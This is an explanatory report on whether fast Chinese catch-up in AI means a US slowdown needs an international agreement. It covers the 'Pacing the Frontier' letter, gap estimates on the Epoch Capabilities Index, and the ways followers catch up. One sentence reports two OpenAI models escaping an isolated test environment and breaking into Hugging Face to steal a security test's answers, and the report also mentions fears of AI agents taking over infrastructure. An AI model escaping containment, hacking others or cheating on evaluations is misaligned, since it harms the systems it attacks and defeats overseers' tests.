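# Fast catch-up in AI and the case for international agreements over restraint by one country

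## The argument in outline

A handful of companies build frontier AI, the most capable artificial intelligence models at a given time, whether or not the public can use them. The strongest models come from the United States, but when an American company develops a new capability, Chinese companies often develop a similar one within months. Many people who worry about the dangers of AI argue that because others catch up so quickly, a country that slowed its own development would gain little time. They conclude that the United States and China, or some wider group, need a binding agreement to slow down together. Others think one country can usefully slow down by itself, or that the leading country should get so far ahead that it doesn't need to bargain.

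A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind in the United States or DeepSeek in China, uses compute to train a model. Compute is the computing power of specialized chips in data centers, measured in chips or in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Training adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well. The developer then sells access to the model or releases it as an open-weight model, publishing the parameters so that anyone can download and run it. Most past gains in capability came from using more compute, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China. Developers now also use their models to help develop AI. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum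 grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If AI systems took over the research that produces stronger AI systems, a process known as recursive self-improvement, progress could become much faster than it is with human researchers.

People who want development slowed mostly worry about two dangers, misuse and loss of control. Misuse includes using a model to carry out cyberattacks or make a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists loss of control among the malfunctions of AI; ASIS, an association of security professionals, summarizes it as a system operating beyond anyone's control, with control hard to regain. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a small case of loss of control that did little damage. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, reached the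 open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a security test they were taking. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved no better could take over much of the internet's infrastructure. He also answers the old objection that nobody would know what to do with the time gained by slowing down. He argues that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behavior from them, whereas today's models show plenty of it.

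The country or company with the strongest models is the leader, and those trying to match it are followers. The gap, or lead, is how far a follower trails, measured in months or in points on a scale of capability. In May 2026, Anthropic put American systems "at least several months ahead" of Chinese ones. A gap in months is the time since the leader had the capability the follower has now. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. It can be longer than the gap, because a follower short of chips may need more time for the next step than the leader did. It can also be much shorter, because followers benefit from diffusion, the spread of models, methods and know-how from those who developed them, and some use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

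### Four premises and a conclusion

With those terms in place, the argument for an agreement takes four steps.

1. Making advanced AI safe needs a slowdown of some length, T.
2. The leader is ahead of its followers by less than T.
3. If the leader stops, the followers keep going and draw level.
4. The followers will not stop unasked.

Therefore a slowdown that is long enough needs the followers' agreement.

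Suppose, for illustration, that safety work needs 24 months and that followers would take 8 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. If the leader stops alone, the frontier stays still for 8 months, and then either the followers pass it or the leader resumes to stay ahead. Either way, the pause is 16 months too short. Premise 2 refers to the lead because people can measure it, but this calculation uses catch-up time, and treating the two as equal requires an extra assumption.

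Eli Lifland (2026) makes almost the same argument in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, holds that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so international coordination is "likely required." This conclusion depends on how low the risk must be. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two, well spent, could greatly reduce the danger. Someone who would settle for that needs a much smaller T, and premise 2 might then be false.

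Premise 4 has some recent support, but it is weaker than it appears. In his September essay, Amodei called for a slowdown and also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). That response doesn't show how Beijing would react to a slowdown without export controls.

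The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises alone. Followers who will not stop voluntarily might still slow down under pressure, for example if their supply of chips is cut off. The argument supports an agreement only if such pressure is not enough. Even then, it shows that an agreement is needed but doesn't show that one is achievable.

### Regulation, a pause by one country, and a mutual pause

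Much of the public quarrel over slowing AI comes from people using the same words for different policies. Safety regulation, in the form American states have adopted or debated, requires large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if they could. The blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of such rules in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025). He put the tests alone at about 0.1% of the cost of a large training run. People at AI labs suggested 1%, including staff time and delay. Alexander allowed perhaps another 1% for further rules, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. On these numbers, a country able to train a model 10 times bigger than its rival's best could still train one about 9.8 times bigger.

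This rough estimate relies on private conversations, but even if it is several times too low, rules of this kind barely reduce the lead. Stricter laws can reduce it more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposes legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. In a passage that Lifland quotes, the suggested limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to improve its successors. This is pacing, which means deliberately developing frontier AI below maximum speed without stopping it. Such a law does reduce the lead somewhat, and the four premises apply to it in a way they do not apply to a disclosure rule.

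In a unilateral pause, one country stops developing more capable models while its rivals promise nothing. This is the strictest kind of unilateral restraint, which covers any rules, slowdowns or pauses that a country or company adopts without a matching commitment from rivals. In a mutual pause, the rivals stop too, under terms that each side can check. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* mocks people for confusing the two. In its invented dialogue, a supporter keeps proposing a deal with China, and an opponent keeps replying that America would be mad to stop alone. The supporter protests that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause", and there is good evidence for this. The campaign group PauseAI asks mainly for a treaty that China would also sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, writes that the aim is not for any country to stop by itself and fall behind.

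By November 2026 "almost nobody" was too strong, because Alexander was arguing against campaigners whose main demand was to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness," or SURA. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, defended them but noted that Alexander still favored a global pause and that the practical differences were smaller than they appeared. Lifland recommends that the United States pause as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then negotiate hard. If talks failed and China seemed set on racing, the United States would resume development, as slowly as it could without losing. In this plan, a pause by one country is a first step toward a mutual one, and the objection that it cannot last long enough does not settle whether to begin it.

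A leading country therefore has three broad options.

- It can restrain itself alone, by slowing or pausing under its own rules. It needs nobody's consent for this, but followers' catch-up time caps what it gains, unless its example changes what they do.
- It can seek an agreement that binds the followers too and so could last for the whole of T. Such a deal depends on verification, the means by which each party checks that the others comply, and on breakout time, which is how long a party that broke the deal would need to reach the forbidden capability.
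- It can follow a wide-lead strategy, trying to keep itself and its allies far enough ahead that they need not bargain with rivals over AI. Anthropic has argued for locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months, mainly by tightening controls on chips and disrupting distillation.

These can be combined, and most of the people quoted above would combine them in some order.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

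For years, the claim that slowing down alone is too risky for anyone came mostly from outside the AI companies, or from executives explaining why they would not slow down. On July 28, 2026, employees of those companies made the claim in an open letter asking for help, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and the blogger Simon Willison later counted 1,324. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

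The signers were senior but made up a small minority of staff. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a tally that compares early signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn. It lists 546 signers at Anthropic (9.8% of employees), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and its DeepMind unit (1.9%). Elon Musk's xAI was missing.

The signers ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research, so that the world could slow down if it needs more time. They do not ask anyone to slow down now. They make the request because the leading companies think they may be close to automating such research, and capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They write that each company and each country faces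 intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

Axios compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. A lab loses ground to less careful competitors if it slows while they race, and takes the lead if it races while they slow. Experts told Nolan that the labs therefore want neutral, government-backed rules that bind every company at once and let somebody verify the slowdown. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI signer, also mentioned antitrust problems among the obstacles to coordinating. The comparison assumes that winning is worth something, and a player who expected the winner to lose control of its own AI would have less reason to race.

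The signers agreed on the request but differed widely over its purpose. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. A third OpenAI signer, who posts as viemccoy, opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google considered deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because a plan is better than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether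 a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought the United States and China would be enough to begin one.

Some critics thought the wording was too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, welcomed the letter but would have asked for the option to stop before automated research got out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with that version in substance but thought many of the signatories would not have signed it.

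The letter's strongest evidence for the four premises concerns the pressure its signers feel at work every day. The signers are less qualified to say how the Chinese government would behave, and their employers have a commercial interest in rules that also hold back rivals. The letter gives no figure for T or for the lead, which is partly why people who disagree so much could all sign it.

### What would test each premise

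Comparisons of American and Chinese models test premise 2. Premise 3 depends on how followers catch up and whether they could maintain their pace without a leader to learn from. What they would choose to do if the leader slowed is relevant to premise 4. Estimates of how long safety work takes would provide a value for T, which premise 1 leaves unspecified, and comparing T with catch-up time gives the value of a pause by one country. Advocates of slowing down without an agreement challenge premise 4 because they hope that an example might influence rivals. They also question whether a slowdown shorter than T is as useless as premise 1 makes it seem.

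The remaining disputes concern the conclusion. The terms of an agreement matter, because one that nobody can verify would not provide the missing months. The speed at which dangerous capabilities spread to more actors matters too. A wide-lead strategy is an attempt to make premise 2 false. Another dispute is whether Washington and Beijing would sign any agreement. Premise 4 leaves this open, because followers who will not stop unasked may also refuse when asked.

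## Measuring how far followers are behind

Figures published in 2026 for how far China lags behind the United States in AI range from a few weeks to nine months. Anyone testing premise 2, that the leader is ahead by less than T, has to choose among them. Much of the spread arises because people use "the gap" to mean different measurements.

To measure the gap, researchers usually put American and Chinese models on one capability scale, pick the highest-scoring Chinese model, and find the first American model that scored at least as high. They then count the months between the two releases. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calls this the backward-looking gap to distinguish it from catch-up time, which can only be forecast.

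### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most comparisons use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A single benchmark is no longer useful for comparing strong models once they all score near 100%. Epoch AI, a research institute, therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses a statistical method from educational testing that can compare students who took different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method.

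For each model Epoch estimates a capability C, which is the model's ECI score. For each benchmark it estimates a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark, as a fraction between 0 and 1, is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope sets how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of ARC-AGI and WeirdML, two benchmarks with the same difficulty (145.4) but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. A model that goes from an ECI of 140 to 150 should rise from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from models' actual scores, and publishes a 90% interval around each ECI score.

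The scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models are meaningful. Scores can shift as new results come in. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 144.6 in an older Epoch table and 146.5 in a newer one. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that difference equals more than a month and a half of progress at the frontier.

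### A worked example: Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026. In a discussion under *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), a commenter named StanislavKrym read its score off Epoch's chart as 162 and noted that GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded that level on April 23, exactly six months before Kimi K3.1 Pro's release.

Epoch's table of scores makes the answer less certain. It lists GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.71 and the next record holder, Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, at 162.48. If K3.1 Pro's unrounded score is 161.6, GPT-5.5 Pro was the first to reach that level and the gap is six months. If it is 162.0, Fable 5 was the first and the gap is four and a half months. These two possible scores for K3.1 Pro differ by less than half a point, while the 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159 to 165.

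The gap in points can widen while the gap in months stays the same. When K3.1 Pro appeared, the strongest American model was GPT-6 Astra, at 169, seven points ahead. On November 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which Epoch's newsletter of November 11 put at 174, widening the gap to 12 points. The six-month figure did not change, because it depends only on when an American model passed 162. At 14 points a year, 12 points is about ten months of progress. The backward-looking gap is therefore slow to reflect a speedup by the leader. The gap in points is the better first measure of how far the follower still has to go if the leader stops today.

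### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some experts put the United States three years or more ahead of China. That belief ended in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, about five weeks after the full release of OpenAI's comparable model, o1. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary RAND published that spring, predicted that China would probably match American models within the year, though the United States would keep its advantage in compute.

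China did not match them on the ECI. The table below applies the three-step method to Epoch AI's scores for some of the Chinese models that were the country's best at release. The last row uses StanislavKrym's reading.

| Chinese model | Released | ECI | Months since a US model first scored as high | Points behind the US leader on release day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
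| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 1, 2025 | 146.5 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 20, 2026 | 151.0 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 23, 2026 | about 162 | 4.5 to 6 | about 7 |

The figure of 1.1 months probably understates R1's lag. Epoch AI itself finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. The 1.1 months are counted from the first American model that beat R1. Counting from September 2024, when o1-mini set the last American record that R1 beat, gives 4.3 months, which fits Epoch's minimum better. OpenAI had also announced a stronger model, o3, in December 2024, before R1 came out, but did not release it until April 2025.

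By the end of 2025, the alarm over R1 had faded. In November, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but still behind the leading American models.

Alarm returned when Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building what users see on a web page). It had 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American AI leaders and policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who wrote that the lag was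 now "a matter of weeks."

A week after the release, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published joint tests of K3's hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best American models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

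K3 lagged by more than four months on the ECI, not a few weeks. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* points out that K3's preliminary score fell exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. This suggests that K3 changed beliefs in Washington much more than it changed how fast China was catching up.

### The estimates from 2026

CAISI's estimate comes from its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026), which used a method similar to Epoch's but included tests that developers had never seen. Epoch's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses the ECI but compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, made the same comparison with data from METR, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they take humans. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight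 AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers Mozilla's report. The newsletter Import AI (2026) summarizes the UK institute's estimates for hacking ability alone.

Two further estimates compare test scores directly and express the gap as a percentage. One comes from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which Caixin Global (2026) covered. The other comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the financial data company, and appears in ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

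Other figures came without a published calculation. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, gave one at a Harvard forum, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). The writer Dan Wang gave another in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*. The highest is in the headline of Ahmed (2026), *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

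| Source | Date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caixin Global (Stanford) | April | Top US and Chinese models, test scores | 2.7% |
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, 16 benchmarks | about 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May | Open-weight and closed models, ECI | 4 months, 8 points |
| ChinaTechNews (Bloomberg Intelligence) | June | US and Chinese models, test scores | 6% |
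| Import AI (UK institute) | July | Open-weight and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware (Mozilla) | September | Open-weight and closed models, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| The Harvard Crimson (Sullivan) | October | Judgment | about 6 months |
| Hoover Institution (Wang) | November | Judgment | 6 to 9 months |
| Ahmed | November | Possible future lag | up to 9 months |

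The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also discusses the size of the gap in *How to increase America's AI lead over China*. Abu Baker cites the paper as evidence that the lag is longer than one to three months.

### Why the estimates differ

Percentage gaps are the easiest to misread. A 6% gap in test scores does not mean that China is 6% less capable, and converting it into months requires knowing how fast scores rise. Under Epoch's formula, models at 162 and 174 should score 97% and 99.8% on ARC-AGI, but 79% and 91% on WeirdML. So the 12 points between K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.2 could appear as a gap of 3 percentage points or 12, depending on the test. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the research program SPAR, put the gap at 1.4% to 6.8%, depending on the metric.

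The choice of tests matters just as much for estimates in months. scaling01 measured Kimi K3's lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Intelligence Index, published by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models for buyers, and at 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. Tasks for AI agents and short programming problems made up 58% of the Intelligence Index at the time, and scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness. The two indexes also gave different results in October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro overtook GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, but it trailed Astra by seven points on the ECI. The Intelligence Index may well be the better guide for a company choosing a coding assistant, but it is a poor one for a government worried about cyberattacks.

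Developers can also tune models to well-known public benchmarks. DeepSeek's own results showed V4 Pro to be about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its tests in advance and found that V4 Pro was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on public mathematics contests, but it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI had kept private. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune more aggressively, in which case the ECI understates the gap. But SPAR found that American and Chinese developers both overstated their models' scores, by about five percentage points on average, with no significant difference between the two countries.

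CAISI's estimate of eight months may also be too long because it treated V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, as China's best. Epoch's scores give V4 Pro about the same lag, but they rank Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, slightly higher. Using K2.6 instead reduces the lag to five months. The two models' 90% intervals overlap, so neither estimate is clearly wrong.

Some estimates, such as Mozilla's, compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. The results are usually similar, because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American. They differ when a Chinese company keeps its best model closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max in 2025. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, but its estimate of 4.4 months is close to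 Epoch's four.

All these methods date a capability from a model's release, and American companies sometimes hold their strongest models back. Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, and the company announced it in April for selected partners. scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's ECI at about 161, close to K3.1 Pro's. If Mythos Preview counts as reaching that level in February, K3.1 Pro's lag grows from six months to eight. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, so adding only the American delay overstates the difference. But an argument about pausing development depends on what each side has built, which outsiders learn late if they rely on public releases.

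Low prices account for some of the excitement about Chinese models, but price is a poor measure of the gap. Mozilla found that the best open model came within three points of the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index at 60% of the price. A lower price helps a model spread faster and win more customers, but it doesn't bring a follower closer to the frontier. A lower price per token (word fragment) can also overstate the saving, because some models use more tokens to reach an answer. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that K3.1 Pro generated 150 million tokens in its tests, compared with 87 million for the median model.

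Measuring the gap between countries leaves out large gaps between companies. Kimi K3 outscored the newest models from both xAI and Meta on the ECI when it was released. Amazon took 177 days to reach the level of Claude Fable 5, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). That is about as long as the US lead over China. If Anthropic or OpenAI paused alone, the first company to catch up might be Chinese or American.

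### Whether the gap is widening

The gap narrowed for most of 2026 but has widened since late October. It fell from 7.5 months in December 2025 to 4.4 months when Kimi K3 came out. The UK institute saw a similar change in hacking ability, where open-weight models had been 6 to 10 months behind through most of 2025. On the ECI, however, Edwards and Emberson found the gap between open and closed models slightly larger in May 2026 than the three months Epoch had reported in October 2025.

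The gap did not narrow further with K3.1 Pro, and Fable 5.2 then widened it to 12 points, more than on any release day in the table above. The gap also widened on the Artificial Analysis index. In September the best open model was three points behind the closed leader, and in early December EconoTimes reported that K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind. Artificial Analysis sometimes revises its index, so those two figures may not be strictly comparable.

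Some widening is normal between releases. If K3.1 Pro is still China's best model, its lag has grown by about six weeks since October just because time has passed. A strong new Chinese model would shrink the lag immediately, but one may be slow to arrive. EconoTimes reported in November that limits on advanced computing could delay GLM-5.5, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, until 2027 and lengthen the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to 12 or more. Ahmed's headline cites export controls, China's still-maturing chip technology and a crackdown on distillation as causes of a lag that may reach nine months.

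All the 2026 estimates given in months are under a year. If making AI safe takes the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, premise 2 is true on all of them, provided the lead is a fair measure of catch-up time. Premise 2 is false on nearly all of them if three months is enough.

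## How followers catch up, and what they would do if the leader slowed

Chinese models are several months behind American ones while both countries develop AI about as fast as they can. The gap might be different if the United States slowed down, so tilmanr and Joachim Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, ask how large it would be in that case. They want American companies to pace themselves even if talks with China fail, and that plan works only if China can't catch up in the meantime.

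One analysis divides Chinese AI capabilities into homegrown and US-derived. The homegrown capabilities come from domestic chips, talent and data. The US-derived ones come from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, researchers who return to China, and the use of American models to do research. An American slowdown would not affect the homegrown capabilities, but it would eventually reduce some of the US-derived ones.

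Followers could keep catching up for some time after the leader stopped, because they could still copy its existing models and methods. Once nothing was left to copy, they would need their own ideas and chips to go further. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) similarly argues that copying rivals' ideas and training on their models' outputs mainly help a company with little compute catch up, and that only its own innovations could put it ahead.

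Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly the recent rate, and the follower trails by a steady seven points. The follower must then be gaining 14 points a year too. Let h be the part of that gain that comes from its own efforts. The rest comes from the leader, in proportion to the gap G, since a wider gap leaves more to copy:

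follower's gain per year = h + kG

The constant k takes whatever value makes the total 14 when the gap is seven. Then the leader stops.

| Share of the follower's gains that came from the leader | Months to draw level | Points above the leader after two years | Months to draw level if copying also becomes impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 21 | 6 |
| Half | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| Three quarters | 11 | 4 | 24 |

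Before the leader stops, nobody could tell these three followers apart by measuring the gap. Afterward, a follower that depends heavily on the leader takes somewhat longer to catch up and makes much less progress in the following year. Premise 3, that followers keep going and draw level, is true in all three rows, but the danger of being overtaken differs greatly between them.

### Why training gets cheaper for followers

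Some catching up needs no access to the leader's models, because the cost of training a model to a given level keeps falling. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify images in a standard test with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple theory of what follows from this. They write a model's performance as

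p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money invested, f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a.

These improvements make a given level of performance cheaper, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). They also let developers build a better model on the same budget, so the biggest investor can advance too (the performance effect). A capability can therefore spread quickly while the same few companies stay ahead.

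A pause would stop the performance effect for the leader, while the access effect would continue for everyone else. Pilz and colleagues describe something similar for tasks where performance has a natural ceiling, although a pause would limit only the leader. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the best developers had almost no room to improve and smaller ones could catch up.

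A rough calculation suggests that better algorithms and growing compute could explain most of the present gap. The compute in the largest training runs had doubled about every six months since 2010, according to figures that Pilz and colleagues cite, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for one image-recognition task every nine months. Together, these trends double the effective size of a training run every 3.6 months. Avi Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. At the growth rates above, a follower would make up that difference in six and a half months, which is close to the gap Epoch measures.

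The match is partly luck, since the growth rates are old and one of them comes from image recognition. It also depends on the follower getting every algorithmic improvement as soon as the leader does. If all those improvements came from American labs and the labs stopped producing them, the follower would have only its growing supply of chips and would take about 11 months to close the same gap.

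Some of the better algorithms come from outside American labs. DeepSeek developed MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while running, and GRPO, which reduces the compute needed to train models to reason. But Epoch AI credits Google and OpenAI with many of the most notable advances, including reasoning models, and expects companies with more compute to keep finding more, because they can run more experiments. If a pause stopped large training runs but let American researchers keep publishing better algorithms, followers would keep getting them.

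### Chips, ideas, people and theft

Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), combined. Chinese companies add to their supply by smuggling chips and by renting them through cloud services. In its policy paper on competition with China, Anthropic describes Chinese labs' talent as world-class and blames their lag on a shortage of compute.

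A pause in American development would not by itself reduce the number of chips in China, and China would go on building its own chip industry. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* predicts that export controls will not prevent this indefinitely, and that Beijing will reach advanced AI "probably within a handful of years." That matters little for a pause of a few months, but a great deal for the slowdown of many years that Lifland has in mind.

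Ideas spread between labs faster than chips do. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training compute. Knowing that something can be done also helps other labs decide where to put their effort. But Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas can make up for having a tenth of the compute. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu also still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could simply copy other labs' results.

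Researchers who move from American companies to Chinese ones bring unpublished know-how with them. But most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice DeepSeek's after adjusting for the cost of living. According to CEPA, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied at Zhejiang University and reportedly made a point of hiring homegrown researchers. So returning staff may help, but at least one leading Chinese lab did well without relying on them.

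Labs also buy training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practices tasks and receives a score. One example is a large codebase with automatic tests. American firms such as Mechanize make these environments. China's own industry for environments and expert-written data is underdeveloped, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

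Theft could close the gap much faster than any of these. A follower that stole the parameters of the leader's best model would catch up at once and could continue training from there. Harjas (2026) writes in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that a security startup called Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employee accounts. A government's hackers could presumably do better. A commenter replying to Abu Baker notes that in the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, China goes from six months behind to two after stealing a model, then progresses more slowly because it lacks compute. The scenario isn't evidence, but it illustrates that a country with stolen parameters would still need chips. Parrack adds that labs are not on track to secure themselves against a state, and that a slower pace would give them time to do so.

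Finally, Chinese researchers can use American models to do their work faster. In Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, Zhang Chi, who worked at the lab from 2025 to 2026, discusses how common Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code is there, but he thinks the gap with American labs is widening. The value of this help is hard to measure even inside the United States. In Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, Denain, a researcher at Epoch, notes that spending by OpenAI's researchers on the company's own coding agent was doubling every month. He takes this as a sign that they find the agent very useful, but not as strong evidence that AI progress is about to become self-sustaining. If such tools become much more important, a leader that kept its best ones private would extend its lead. During a pause, followers would keep using the tools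 already on sale.

### What distillation transfers

tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may have a large effect and because they think something can be done about it. The technique that first bore the name, in 2015, trained the weaker model (the student) to match the stronger one's (the teacher's) probabilities for every possible output. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal enough for that, so distillers today mostly send large numbers of prompts and train on the text of the answers, as Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. They never need the teacher's parameters, so guarding the parameters does not stop them.

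What followers gain from a stronger model depends on the stage of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good solutions to problems. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A stronger model can write practice problems and solutions for the first two stages, lay out its reasoning step by step for the follower's model to imitate, and remove errors from other training data.

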